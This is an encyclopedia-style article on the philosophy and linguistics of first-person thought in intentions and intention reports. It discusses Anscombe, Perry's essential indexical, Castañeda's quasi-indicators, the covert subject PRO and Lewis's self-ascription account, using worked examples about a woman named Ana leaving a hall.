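# The First-Person Element in Intentions and in Reports of Intentions

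## Intending, and thinking of oneself as oneself

An intention is the state of being committed to doing something. People nearly always express their own intentions in the first person, as in "I'm going home" or "I intend to go home". Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century over what the "I" contributes. Some hold that it stands for a way of thinking about oneself that no name or description can replace, so that a person alone in a hall who says "I intend to go home" has not said the same thing as "the only person in the hall intends to go home". Others hold that the first person plays no special role. The dispute also concerns the grammar of sentences about other people's intentions and whether a computer program can act.

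Elizabeth Anscombe began *Intention* (1957) with what people say about their own future actions. In "The First Person" (1975), she argued that "I" is not a referring expression. According to *What am I and What am I doing?*, her views of "I" and of action are deeply connected. From 1966 onwards, Hector-Neri Castañeda wrote a series of papers on thoughts about oneself and on the pronouns other people use to report them. He built the results into a theory of practical thinking in *Thinking and Doing* (1975).

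### Intention, desire and prediction

At half past five, Ana may intend to go home at six. She may also be packing her bag with the intention of going home, and later, on the train, she is going home intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats the relation between these three as the main problem for a theory of intention. Donald Davidson at first (1963) tried to do without a separate state of intending. On his account, saying that Ana packs with the intention of going home only redescribes her packing in terms of an attitude in favour of actions of a certain kind and a belief that packing is an action of that kind. He had given this up by 1978 because someone can intend to do something, such as review a book, without having done anything about it yet. Most philosophers of action have since taken intention to be a mental state. Michael Thompson and others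 who follow Anscombe disagree. They think that to intend to go home is already to be under way towards going home, however little one has done.

On both views an intention involves commitment, but a desire need not. Ana may start wanting to go home at lunchtime but stay until nine because she has promised to finish a report. Even if she wants to go home more than anything else, she may not yet have decided to go. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intention "is not merely predominant desire".

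Ordinary speakers draw the line in much the same place. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) asked how people tell whether someone merely wishes to do a thing or has decided to do it. They suggested that people go by what the attitude is about, its place in the person's reasoning, and how committed the person is. People can want world peace, or want somebody else to leave the room, but they normally intend only their own actions. Malle and Knobe collected nearly 400 uses of verbs of desire ("want", "wish", "hope") and verbs of intention ("intend", "plan", "decide") from a database of news texts. The words after the verb concerned the person with the attitude in 98 per cent of cases for verbs of intention, but only 63 per cent for verbs of desire. They also asked students to choose the missing verb in sentences such as "I am serious: I ___ you to be back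 by midnight". For that sentence, 94 per cent chose a verb of desire, but without the "you", 82 per cent chose a verb of intention.

Students' choice of verb also depended on how far the person described had got in his reasoning. When a sentence about a man called Carl first gave his reason, that he wished to look generous to his relatives, 97 per cent of students completed "so he ___ to make a large charity donation" with "intend", "plan" or "decide". When the sentence went on to say that he knew little about charities, suggesting that he was still deliberating, only 43 per cent did. These figures describe English usage and the ordinary concept of intention, which is all Malle and Knobe claim, and they do not settle whether an intention must, by its nature, concern the person who has it.

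A prediction can have exactly the same wording as an expression of intention. Ana says on the telephone, "I'm going to be home by seven." If a friend asks why, she might answer that the train gets in at ten to, which is evidence that it will happen. Or she might answer that her sister is coming to dinner, which is a reason for being home by seven and tells the friend nothing about the trains. Anscombe placed the distinction here, in the kind of justification that the speaker gives, if the speaker gives any. (Her own name for the evidence-based statement is an "estimate of the future", because she lets "prediction" cover orders and expressions of intention as well.)

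Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, considers a possible objection to the distinction. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam", and intends to fail in order to annoy his parents, could defend the statement with what looks like evidence: "Because I always do what I want." Speaks does not consider this a serious objection, because the reply is evidence only for a listener who already thinks the student intends to fail.

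### What one intends, and how one says it

The word "intention" is ambiguous in the same way as "belief". Ana's intention can be the state she is in, which began when she decided to go home and will last until she gets there or changes her mind. It can also be what she intends, to go home, which philosophers call the content. What someone intends can come about without their commitment to it playing any part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to skip breakfast and then skips it because he forgets about it.

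It is hard to say what sort of thing the content of an intention is. The content of a belief fits naturally into a that-clause, as in "Ana believes that the train is late." Thompson and others have pointed out that "I intend to go home" resists this treatment. "I intend that I will be going home" suggests that the speaker does not mind whether she gets there. With "I intend that I will have got home", she seems not to mind whether she goes herself or someone carries her. "I intend that I go home" sounds like a policy for every evening. These philosophers conclude that what one intends is something to do, not a state of affairs. One reply is that the right that-clause exists but is clumsier: "I intend that I will get home by going home." On either view, "to go home" contains no word for the person who is to go, yet nobody who hears Ana say "I intend to go home" wonders whom she means.

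A person expresses an intention by saying what they are going to do, as someone who has decided to do it. Ana does this when she stands up and says "I'm going home", although the sentence contains no word for intending. *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* (2017) observes that Anscombe's opening list of the uses of the concept starts with expressions of this kind, not with having an intention. According to Anscombe, such a statement can turn out false either because the speaker was lying or because the speaker did not carry out the intention.

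An intention report is a sentence used to say that someone intends something, such as "Ana intends to go home". If a colleague says this and a crisis then keeps Ana at work all night, the report was still true, because it was only about what she was committed to when the colleague spoke. "I intend to go home" has the form of a report about oneself, but people mostly use it to express the intention.

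### Indexicals

"I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where. Perry (1997) writes in *Indexicals and Demonstratives* that "When you use the word 'I' it designates you", and when he uses it, it designates him. "Now", "here" and "you" work similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* (2001) notes that two people who utter the same sentence may therefore say different things, even if the sentence has a single linguistic meaning. For example, "I'm from Nebraska" is true when Perry says it and false when most other people do.

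David Kaplan gave the standard account of how this works. The stable meaning of an indexical, which he called its character, is a function from contexts to contents. A context consists of a speaker, a time, a place and the surrounding circumstances. The character of "I" takes each context to the speaker in it, and the character of "now" takes it to the time. If Ana and her colleague Ben both say "I'm going home", their sentences have the same character but are about different people. If Ana says "I'm going home" and Ben says "Ana is going home", their sentences differ in character, but both say of the same woman that she is going home.

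An example set in a supermarket provides the best-known argument against a conclusion one might draw from the second pair, that "I" is only a short way for Ana to mention Ana.

### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, but Perry couldn't catch up with the shopper. At last he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart and stopped to straighten it.

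Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That belief was true, and he was the shopper, but he stopped only when he acquired a belief that he would have put as "I am making a mess". If he had instead explained himself by saying "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess", his hearers would have accepted the explanation only because they assume that he knows he is John Perry. If he had taken himself for de Gaulle, "I came to believe that de Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained his stopping just as well. The explanation that uses Perry's name therefore depends on a further belief, "I am John Perry". This is a linking belief, one that connects a name or a description to oneself, and it also contains "I".

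A longer description does not solve the problem. Perry imagines that he was thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. He must still believe that he is that philosopher to act on the news that the philosopher is making a mess. The description could also be wrong, since he might have shaved and gone to a different shop but forgotten both. His belief about the bearded philosopher would then be false, while "I am making a mess" would remain true.

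Even a belief that picks out the right man directly, without a description, is not enough. Perry adds mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees himself in one, takes the figure for another shopper, points and says, truly, "He is making a mess." He has picked himself out by pointing rather than by a description, yet instead of stopping he pushes his cart faster.

In each of these cases he lacks a first-person thought, also called a *de se* thought, from the Latin for "of oneself". To have one is to think of oneself as oneself, not merely of someone who happens to be oneself. PhilPapers' *Self-Consciousness* uses the same contrast to define self-consciousness. The difference is easy to miss in daily life because people rarely forget who they are. Castañeda illustrated it with a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory, a story Perry (2023) retells in *On Knowing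 Who I Am*. The soldier could later read about the hero of that battle without ever thinking "that was me".

"Now" raises the same problem as "I". A professor in Perry's 1979 paper wants to be on time for a meeting and has believed all along that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office. He gets up when he comes to believe, as he would put it, that the meeting "starts now".

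Perry's solution was to separate the state that a believer is in from what he believes by being in it. All the well-meaning shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, and it leads each of them to look in his own cart. But each believes something about a different person. A bystander can believe of Perry exactly what Perry believes of himself without glancing at her own cart. Some philosophers prefer to say that each thinker has a set of propositions that only he can grasp. Perry admitted that he had no conclusive argument against such propositions, though he did not think the supermarket case forced anyone to accept them. In his first note, he credits Castañeda with having already made many of the paper's points.

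### Three separate questions

Perry's shopper acquires a belief, so extending the point to intentions takes further argument. One question is whether any name or description can replace "I" in an intention without changing what is intended. If one can, then Ana would intend the same thing in intending to go home as in intending that the person it picks out should go home.

The content of a report of an intention is a separate question, because other people can make the report. Ben cannot use "I" to refer to Ana, since when he says it, the word refers to him. If Ana's intention has a first-person element, Ben's sentence "Ana intends to go home" must either convey that element in some other way or leave it out. Someone could be certain that the "I" in Ana's own thought is irreplaceable and still not know which of these the sentence does.

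Another question is whether a being with no first-person thoughts could do anything intentionally. Facts about words do not settle it. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) protests that many readers thought he had answered it in 1979. He had meant that an indexical is sometimes essential for conveying information. When Jane looks at her watch, tells her office-mate "The meeting starts now" and dashes off, he understands why she is leaving, which he would not have done if she had said "The meeting starts at noon". It does not follow that Jane needs an inner counterpart of the word "now" to have the belief that makes her leave, and Perry says he never claimed that she does. In his view, perception already gives any animal information about what is happening around it at that moment, without a mental word for the animal or the moment.

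Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, defends a requirement on action. The requirement concerns states of mind rather than vocabulary, since speakers of a language without indexicals could presumably still act. He asserts it only for a class of actions that humans commonly perform, and leaves open whether a godlike being outside space could act just by imagining the world to be a certain way. His main opponents, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, maintain that nobody has given a good argument for any clear version of the claim.

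## Why no description can replace "I" in an intention

At five to six Ana is standing in the hall of the building where she works. She thinks Ben is there too, stacking chairs behind the stage curtain, but he left by a side door ten minutes ago and she is alone. Three sentences about that moment look as if they might come to the same thing:

- "I intend to go home", when Ana says it
- "The only person in the hall intends to go home", whoever says it
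- "I intend that the only person in the hall go home", when Ana says it

When Ana says "I", the word picks her out, and so does "the only person in the hall". If "I" were just short for that description, she could use the description instead without changing anything that matters to the intention.

### The only person in the hall

Ana has decided to go home. She is the only person in the hall, but she thinks there are two people there, so she believes that "the only person in the hall" describes no one. If asked, she will accept "I intend to go home" and reject "The only person in the hall intends to go home", although both are true. She is wrong about how many people are in the hall, but she isn't contradicting herself, as she would be if she said "I intend to go home, and I don't intend to go home."

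Suppose Ana is alone in the hall and intends to go home. "The only person in the hall intends to go home" is then true. When Ben comes back for his scarf, the sentence stops being true because the hall now has two people in it. Ana's intention hasn't changed, and she may not even have heard the door. If she then leaves and Ben, who also intends to go home, stays behind, the sentence becomes true again, but because of Ben's intention.

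In that sentence, though, the description identifies who has the intention and is not part of what that person intends, which is still "to go home". How those words concern a particular person is a question about the grammar of reports. To replace "I" within the intention, the description has to come after "intend", as in "I intend that the only person in the hall go home".

Ana could not sensibly intend that while she thinks Ben is with her, so suppose instead that she has to clear the building before the alarm comes on at six. The entry system on her phone shows one person in the hall. That person is Ana, but she has come in by the wrong door and believes she is in the annexe, which looks much the same, so she thinks the person on the screen is somebody else. She intends that the only person in the hall go home. Instead of putting her coat on, she goes out into the corridor to look for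 that person.

While Ana is looking, a cleaner called Femi enters the hall by the other door. Ana calls to him from the corridor to go home, and he goes. If she intended that whoever was the only person in the hall should go home, she has now done what she intended, although she is still at work. If she had intended to go home herself, sending Femi home would not have carried out that intention.

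One can also read Ana's intention as about the particular person her phone had registered, whoever might come in later. On this reading, only her own departure would fulfil the intention. Yet she would still have gone out into the corridor to find that person. She sets off for home herself only if she first notices the sign on the wall and forms the linking belief "I am the only person in the hall".

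Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, applied the point to intentions. When a man called Jones intends to go home, his thought links an idea of himself to an idea of going home, and that link gives the intention its power to cause action. Baker holds that Jones must be thinking of himself in the first-person way, and that linking going home with "someone-who-is-in-fact-himself" is not enough.

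"I intend to go home" and "I intend that the only person in the hall go home" differ in both the description and the that-clause. The that-clause makes a difference of its own, as it did when Ana seemed not to mind whether someone carried her home. Francescotti (2024), in *Intention, Action, and De Se Indexicality*, repeats an example that James Higginbotham credited to Michael Martin. Someone who intends to stop smoking intends to do the stopping, whereas someone who merely intends that he stop smoking could achieve it by paying a person to take his cigarettes away by force. A fair test therefore compares the description with "I" inside the same that-clause, and even there the description cannot replace "I". Ana could not fulfil an intention that she herself go home by sending Femi, and she would not have to search the corridor for the person concerned.

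Ana's plan to clear the hall also contains another "I", which is easy to overlook. Baker discusses the sentence "Jake intends for Dan to go home", which seems to leave Jake out of what he intends. She suggests that, if the sentence reports an intention at all, Jake intends to do something himself that will lead to Dan's going home, such as telling him to go. If the same is true of Ana, she would express part of her intention as "I'm going to get them out". She could then use the description for whoever is to go home, but she would still need "I" for the person who is to see to it. Not everyone accepts that intentions about other people always have this form.

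### Names and mirrors

A proper name avoids some of these problems. People walking in and out of the hall don't affect whom "Ana" refers to, and sending Femi away cannot fulfil an intention that Ana go home. But people can forget their own names. In Baker's story, kidnappers hit J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire, on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont. He remembers nothing and barely earns a living on a sheep farm, where he reads about the missing J. Johnson. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery, and at about the same time he reads that J. Johnson's financial empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is poor.

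Baker concludes that "I am wealthy" and "J. Johnson is wealthy" express different beliefs, since Johnson can have either without the other. Her example is about beliefs, but the distinction also applies to intentions. Suppose Johnson, who doesn't know that he is J. Johnson, reads that J. Johnson's family wants him back. He intends that J. Johnson go home to New York, so he pins up notices and asks questions at the bus station, but he doesn't buy himself a ticket. When he intends to go home himself that evening, he walks back to the farm.

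One can hold that "I intend that I go home" and "I intend that Ana go home" have the same content when Ana says them, since both require the same woman to get to the same place. Perry's distinction between a believer's state and what he believes allows this view. The difference would then lie in Ana's state, not in what she intends. Even so, replacing "I" with her name would turn an intention that leads her to head for the door into one that might not.

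A demonstrative such as "that person" cannot replace "I" either. Suppose Ana sees a tired woman reflected in the dark glass of the far doors and does not recognise herself. She decides, "That person is going home," and walks towards the glass to tell her so. In a more urgent example, quoted by Francescotti, Kaplan sees the reflection of a man whose trousers appear to be on fire. What he does depends on whether he thinks "His pants are on fire" or "My pants are on fire", although he may be thinking of the same man either way. "That person" and "his" are context-dependent words too, so an intention does not move a person to act just because it contains an indexical.

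### What the linking belief contains

In each of these cases a linking belief would be enough to get the person moving. One might conclude that a description together with a belief can replace "I", even if a description alone cannot. Once Ana has read the sign on the wall, she can reason like this:

- The only person in the hall is to go home.
- I am the only person in the hall.
- So I am to go home.

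But the middle line contains "I", the word that the description had to replace. Ana is carrying a green bag, so we might rewrite the line as "The woman with the green bag is the only person in the hall." It follows only that the woman with the green bag is to go home. Ana may have forgotten which bag she picked up that morning, in which case she also needs to believe "I am the woman with the green bag". We could add that the woman with the green bag is Ana Silva and that Ana Silva is the newest member of staff. However many such identities we add, she can conclude only that somebody with yet another name or description is to go home.

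Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, give a general argument for this. They call information objective if it holds equally for everyone, as "Paris is in France" does. Imagine that Ana and Ben each receive a complete list of the objective truths and know nothing else. The list says that Ana is the only person in the hall and that Ben is on a station platform. If Ana could work out from the list alone that she was in the hall, Ben could follow the same steps and conclude that he was in the hall, which is false. Since they have the same evidence, it would be odd if only one of them could rationally reach that conclusion. If Ana already knew "I am Ana", she could easily work out the rest, but then she would have started with a first-person belief.

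David Lewis (1979) imagined two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the highest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of them he is. Prosser thinks it plausible that they lack something they would need to act. The same gap occurs in ordinary life when people learn facts about themselves without realising that the facts are about them. Baker, using the example of Oedipus, says that a person seems able to infer a new first-person belief only from premises that already include one.

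Whichever description Ana had in mind would need its own linking belief. This is a problem even for the view that "I" is short for a different description on each occasion, which would explain why nobody can produce a translation that always works. Perry also saw no reason to think that a speaker always has a suitable description available. When he says "I believe it is now time to rake the leaves", he need not have a way of thinking of that moment that fits no other. A patient coming round from an anaesthetic may likewise intend to sit up before she can remember her name, where she is or anything else that would distinguish her from the patient in the next bed.

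### The objection from opacity

Some philosophers accept all these examples but deny that they show anything special about "I". They start from a familiar puzzle about names in reports of thought. We can usually swap two names for the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives the example that Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, and Istanbul is Constantinople, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. But Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, and it does not seem to follow that she believes Clark Kent can fly, although they are the same man. Philosophers call contexts like "Lois believes that ..." opaque, and they disagree about why swapping names seems to fail there.

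Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever retell Perry's supermarket story using Superman. In their version, which Torre and Weber quote, the shopper wants to tell Clark Kent that Kent is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman while looking for him. When the shopper realises that Superman is Clark Kent, he stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. His behaviour changes because his beliefs change, just as Perry's did, but his new belief connects two names for someone other than himself. Cappelen and Dever conclude that Perry's case is an ordinary case of opacity.

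Ofra Magidor (2015) makes a similar point about a man who has lost his memory in a library and reads his own biography without learning who he is. She suggests that he could also finish a book containing every truth about the planet Venus under the name "Hesperus" without knowing whether Phosphorus is a planet, although "Phosphorus" is another name for Venus. Francescotti notes that Tiffany had already attributed Perry's cases to opacity in 2000. Morgan (2023) explains the general idea by imagining the class of mammals native to Wyoming or France. Its members have warm blood, but so do mammals from everywhere else. On this view, thoughts containing "I" have in common only what they share with other thoughts.

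The objection also applies to intentions. Suppose Ben intends to give his keys to the caretaker. He knows Mr Okafor by sight but doesn't know that Mr Okafor is the caretaker. Ben will say "I intend to give my keys to the caretaker" but deny that he intends to give them to Mr Okafor. He walks past Mr Okafor with the keys in his hand, then turns round and hands them over when a colleague tells him who the caretaker is.

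This removes one piece of evidence from the hall example. Ana accepts "I intend to go home" and rejects "The only person in the hall intends to go home", but Ben's answers about the keys follow the same pattern, and nobody thinks "the caretaker" is a special kind of expression. The description also stops fitting Ana when someone walks in, but the same would happen if it replaced her name instead of "I".

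### Where linking beliefs come to an end

A defender of the first person has to point to something that happens with "I" and not with other terms. The best candidate is the way linking beliefs lead to action. When Ben learns that Mr Okafor is the caretaker, he hands over the keys only because he already knows that Mr Okafor is the man who has just walked past him. If he had known Mr Okafor only as a name on the staff list, he would still be standing there with the keys. The shopper can speak to Superman because he knows that Superman is in front of him. In both cases the news connects two ways of thinking about another man, and it leads to action because the person who receives it already knows how that man is placed in relation to himself.

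To act on her intention to go home, Ana may have to find out where the door is or when the train leaves, but she needs no further belief about who is to go. "I am I" would give her no new information. If she instead thinks of the person who is to go as "Ana", "the only person in the hall" or "that person in the mirror", she also needs a belief that connects that name or description with "I", such as "I am Ana".

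A description seems unable to replace "I" because a person can do things to herself that she cannot do to anyone else. Prosser imagines Smith and Jones sitting opposite each other, both wanting Smith's arm to go up. Smith can simply raise it, but Jones has to reach across and lift it. Anyone can know that Smith is able to raise Smith's arm at will, but only Smith can know this in the way that lets her do it. Torre and Weber make a similar comparison between Perry and a fellow shopper called Susan. If Perry's trousers caught fire, the belief he would express with "I" would make him drop and roll, while Susan's belief about him, which she would express with "you", might make her run for the fire extinguisher.

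Cappelen and Dever answer that one belief can lead two people to act differently because they can make different movements. Perry can bend Perry's body down to the sack, and Susan cannot. If Cappelen and Dever are right, an intention that Ana go home might move Ana's legs without any linking belief. But J. Johnson can buy a bus ticket, and he does not buy one when he intends that J. Johnson go home. So Cappelen and Dever need to explain why an intention of this kind sometimes moves the person it concerns and sometimes does not. Torre and Weber think other philosophers have already shown Cappelen and Dever's answer to be inadequate. Substituting words in the hall example cannot settle the larger question of whether an impersonal explanation of action could be complete.

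Torre and Weber also concede that the contrast between confusions about two names and confusions about oneself is not so clean. They had wanted to say that objective information is always enough to clear up the first kind, whereas the second also requires first-person information. But few people could single out an acquaintance without mentioning their own relation to him. They think of him as the man they met in the shop that morning, not as the man with a certain DNA sequence, and if he had an exact duplicate elsewhere, a description of his qualities would fit both men. So "I" may already be involved in many ordinary confusions about names. This weakens the contrast but does not help the objectors much, because it suggests that thoughts about other people often depend on first-person thought, not that "I" is one more name.

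The reply does not show that "I" is unique, because "now" works in the same way. The professor, for example, sat in his office until he thought that the meeting was starting now. Perry recalls that Castañeda called both "I" and "now" essential indexicals. But not every indexical is essential. Prosser invents the word "hereHC", which refers to wherever Herman Cappelen is when it is used. Its reference changes with the context, but nobody would claim that people need it in order to act. Prosser does not count "that" as essential either, because someone can use it to talk about something they hear without any idea which direction the sound is coming from.

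Ruth Millikan goes further and denies that the thought behind "I" is an indexical at all. In a 1990 passage that Francescotti quotes, she describes having an inner name for herself, her "active self name", which names a person whose behaviour she knows how to bring about directly. "What has knowhow to do with indexicality?" she asks. Such a name would lead to action without a linking belief, so the hall example does not count against it. It would still have to be a different mental name from the "J. Johnson" that the man on the sheep farm learned from the newspaper, since that name led him only as far as the bus station.

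## What a report of someone's intention says

Ben has left the building, but he can still report Ana's intention. He can say "Ana intends to go home" or, if he knows she is alone, "The only person in the hall intends to go home". Neither sentence contains "I", so both might seem to leave out whatever "I" contributes to Ana's own thought.

Reports of the form "X intends to go home" keep the first-person element of the intention. Ana was the only person in the hall, but she mistook it for the annexe and intended that the only person in the hall go home. It would have been false to say "The only person in the hall intends to go home", because that sentence is true only if she intends to go home herself, thinking of herself in the first person. The description "the only person in the hall" picks out who has the intention, and the first-person element comes from the unpronounced subject of the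 infinitive "to go home".

### Reporting another person's "I"

The same difficulty arises whenever people report what someone else thinks about himself. In *Quasi-Indexical Attitudes*, Kapitan (1999) imagines that the chair of his department tells him, "I am upset about the Dean's report." If Kapitan passes this on as "The Chair said that I am upset about the Dean's report", his hearers will think Kapitan is upset. "The Chair said that the Chair is upset about the Dean's report" loses the first-person perspective. Direct quotation keeps the "I", but it doesn't suit thoughts a person would never put into words, and the reporter may still have to explain what the speaker meant. The natural solution is "The Chair said that he himself is upset about the Dean's report."

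Castañeda called indexicals "indicators" and called "he himself" in sentences like this one a "quasi-indicator". It represents an "I" in another person's thought but is not an indexical. Its reference depends on an earlier expression in the sentence, here "the Chair", and not on who is speaking. A quasi-indicator occurs only in the clause that follows a psychological verb such as "said" or "believes", and the expression it depends on is outside that clause. Replacing the quasi-indicator with that expression can make a true report false. After the man on the sheep farm wins the lottery, "J. Johnson believes that he himself is wealthy" is true, but "J. Johnson believes that J. Johnson is wealthy" is false.

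Quasi-indicators also complicate the rule that lets us infer "The train is late" from "Tom knows that the train is late". We cannot infer "He himself is happy" from "Tom knows that he himself is happy", because "he himself" would have nothing to refer back to. We have to infer "Tom is happy" instead. Orilia and Rapaport recall in *Thought, Language, and Ontology* that Castañeda noticed the problem. Rapaport and his colleagues later dealt with it in a computer program that represents people's beliefs.

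In everyday English a plain "he" or "she" usually serves the same purpose, but it is ambiguous. Reinhart (1990), in *Self-Representation*, a lecture on how language represents first-person thought, describes a broadcast manager called Lucie who asks to hear samples of women in conversation so that she can choose a female voice for an advertisement. Without telling her, the technician records her too and includes the recording among the samples. Lucie doesn't recognise her voice and rejects it as too aggressive. "Lucie thought that she sounded too aggressive" is true if it means that she thought this of a woman who was in fact Lucie, but false if it means that she had a thought she would have put as "I sound too aggressive".

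Even "she herself" can be ambiguous when a report contains two thinkers. Kapitan's example is "Isabella knows that Maria believes that she herself is happy." A speaker may mean that Isabella knows that Maria has a thought of the form "I am happy," or that Isabella knows something about herself, namely that Maria thinks her happy.

### Whether the report repeats the thought

Castañeda changed his mind about how much a quasi-indicator conveys. He first held that when someone says "Tom believes that he himself is happy", the words after "that" express exactly the proposition that Tom expresses with "I am happy". Robert Merrihew Adams challenged this view in private correspondence. According to Orilia and Rapaport, Castañeda then came to think that the words only depict Tom's thought. On this later view, they come as close to it as another person's words can, but express a different, closely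 connected proposition.

In Kapitan's analysis, a quasi-indicator such as "he himself" combines two pieces of information. In "The Chair says that he himself is upset about the Dean's report", it takes from "the Chair" the person whom the thought is about, and it adds that this person thought of himself in the way that people express with "I". Kapitan rejects two alternatives. If "he himself" expressed only a general idea of self, the same report about the Provost would attribute the same statement to him as to the Chair, although each man was talking about himself. Nor can it express the particular way in which the Chair thinks of himself, because Kapitan thinks that only the Chair can think in that way, so no reporter could express it.

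Eros Corazza has tried to restore Castañeda's first view. He leaves ways of thinking out of the proposition, so Tom and the reporter can express the same proposition about Tom. On his analysis, the reporter also attributes to Tom the state of being ready to accept the sentence "I am happy". Perry similarly separates a believer's state from what he believes. Kapitan and Corazza disagree about where the first-person element belongs, but on either analysis Ben can report that Ana has a first-person thought without having that thought himself.

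A report may leave out much else. In another of his examples, Kapitan believes that he ought to present a medal to a man called Henry at ten o'clock on 15 May, and he intends to do it. When the time comes, he must recognise the medal on the table, the man in the row of chairs and the hour on his watch before he can form the intention that he would express as "I shall now give this medal to that man". A colleague who says "Kapitan intends to give Henry the medal at ten" conveys that Kapitan himself is to do the giving, but leaves out "this", "that" and "now", without which Kapitan could not have picked up the right object.

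### The unspoken subject of "to go home"

Reports of intentions rarely contain "he himself" or "she herself". "Ana intends that she herself go home" is grammatical but stilted, and nearly everyone would say "Ana intends to go home". Linguists call the understood subject of the infinitive PRO and write the sentence as "Ana intends [PRO to go home]".

Generative linguists of the 1960s had a simpler account, in which a speaker starts with something like "Ana intends Ana to go home" and a rule of grammar deletes the second "Ana" because it is identical to the first. Jerry Morgan (1970), in *On the criterion of identity for noun phrase deletion*, argued that simple identity is not an adequate condition for the rule. Ana intended the tired woman she saw reflected in the glass to go home, and that woman was Ana. But it would have been false to say at that moment that Ana intended to go home.

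After a verb like "hope" or "intend", PRO has to stand for the person as she thinks of herself in the first-person way. In *How (not) to control PRO*, Sportiche (2024) gives the example "John hopes to win", which he takes to mean the same as "John hopes: 'I will win'". "John hopes that he will win" has this meaning too, but it can also be true if John is backing a runner on a screen and doesn't realise that the runner is himself.

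PRO is stricter than even "himself". In *What is Special About the First Person?*, Higginbotham (2004) compares two ways of reporting a memory. It is consistent to say that John remembered himself walking to school but didn't realise the walking was his, since he might remember a boy on a road and take the boy for his brother. But it makes no sense to say that John remembered walking to school and didn't realise the walking was his. Higginbotham finds a similar contrast between "John feels sad" and "John feels that he is sad". The second could be true because John has watched his own behaviour or believed what his friends told him.

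The infinitive does not have this effect after every verb. Oedipus has killed his father, Laius, without knowing who Laius was. Sportiche points out that "Oedipus deserves to be punished" can be true even though Oedipus doesn't think of himself as the killer. "Deserve" does not describe a state of mind, so the truth of the sentence doesn't depend on how Oedipus thinks of himself. PRO is absent when the infinitive has a spoken subject, as in "Jill intends Jack to go running". However, Matthew Babb, whose view Daniel Morgan discusses in *Impersonal Intentions* (2018), would read that sentence as "Jill intends to see to it that Jack goes running".

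Ben's sentence therefore has the structure "The only person in the hall intends [PRO to go home]". PRO gets its reference from the description, but the description is not part of what Ana intends, so the sentence can be true even if she believes two people are in the hall.

### Lewis's account

What does PRO contribute to the content of Ana's intention, if not her name or a description of her? One answer comes from David Lewis, who took the content of a belief to be a property that the believer ascribes to himself. In his example of the two gods, neither god knows where he lives. Lewis concluded that they did not lack belief in a further proposition. If the god on the highest mountain found out where he lived, he would ascribe to himself the property of living there.

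Logicians write the property of going home as

λx. x goes home

The λ shows that x is a blank to be filled. A person has the property if a true sentence results from putting that person's name in the blank. If we extend Lewis's account from belief to intention, this property is the content of Ana's intention to go home. She carries out the intention if she comes to have the property. When she mistook the hall for the annexe, the content of her intention was a different property:

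λx. x lives in a world where the only person in the hall goes home

If Femi is alone in the hall and goes home, Ana and everyone else alive acquire this property, even though Ana is still at work. But nobody can give Ana the property of going home by going home in her place.

The account also fits the way people compare intentions. If Ben is on his way to the station, one can say that Ana intends to go home and Ben intends the same thing. They do intend the same property, although her intention requires her to reach her home and his requires him to reach his. (The blank has to be filled twice, since "home" here means x's home.)

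Neither "I" nor "Ana" occurs in "λx. x goes home", so the first-person element now lies in the relation between Ana and the property rather than in the content. When she pointed at the reflection and decided that the woman was going home, she connected the property with herself, but not in the way the account requires. As Reinhart points out, Lewis treats self-ascription as basic. The account describes what Ana and Ben have in common, but it does not explain thinking of oneself as oneself in simpler terms.

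### Applying the account to sentences

Lewis extended his analysis to every belief. On his account, someone who believes that a page is white ascribes to himself the property of being in surroundings where the page is white. Reinhart finds this disturbing for linguists, who expect the clause "this page is white" to have the same kind of meaning wherever it occurs. Chierchia (1989), in *Anaphora and attitudes "De Se"*, adapted the idea for linguistics. In Reinhart's summary of his version, only first-person beliefs have properties as their contents. "Alfred believes that his trousers are on fire" then has two possible structures:

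- (λx. x believes that x's trousers are on fire) (Alfred)
- believe (Alfred, λx. x's trousers are on fire)

The first is true if Alfred believes that a certain man's trousers are on fire, and that man is in fact Alfred. He might have seen the man in a mirror. For the second to be true, Alfred has to ascribe to himself the property of having burning trousers. Chierchia adds a rule that the second entails the first, because anyone who thinks "my trousers are on fire" also believes this of the person he is.

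Chierchia supports his version with sentences like "Alfred believes he is a genius, and Felix believes the same thing", which can mean that Felix believes himself to be a genius. This reading is hard to explain if the first belief is about Alfred alone, but easy if "the same thing" refers to the property of being a genius. Reinhart replies that the same puzzle arises without any first-person thought. If another manager, Lili, also fails to recognise her own recording, one can say that Lucie thought she sounded too aggressive and Lili thought the same thing. "Alfred sold his car and Felix sold the same thing" can likewise mean that Felix sold his own car, and selling a car involves no belief. Her objection weakens the argument about "the same thing", including the version about Ana and Ben. But Reinhart accepts that infinitives such as "to go home" may stand for properties, whatever the truth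 about belief.

Later linguists have stated the account using pairs of a person and a possible world. For Ana's intention, we collect every pair ⟨a, w⟩ such that her being a in w is compatible with what she intends. "Ana intends to go home" is true if, in each of these pairs, a goes home in w. The person a varies because Ana may be wrong about who she is. Sportiche discusses a man called John who thinks he is Ann and hopes to win. Informally, on this analysis, John hopes that whoever he is wins.

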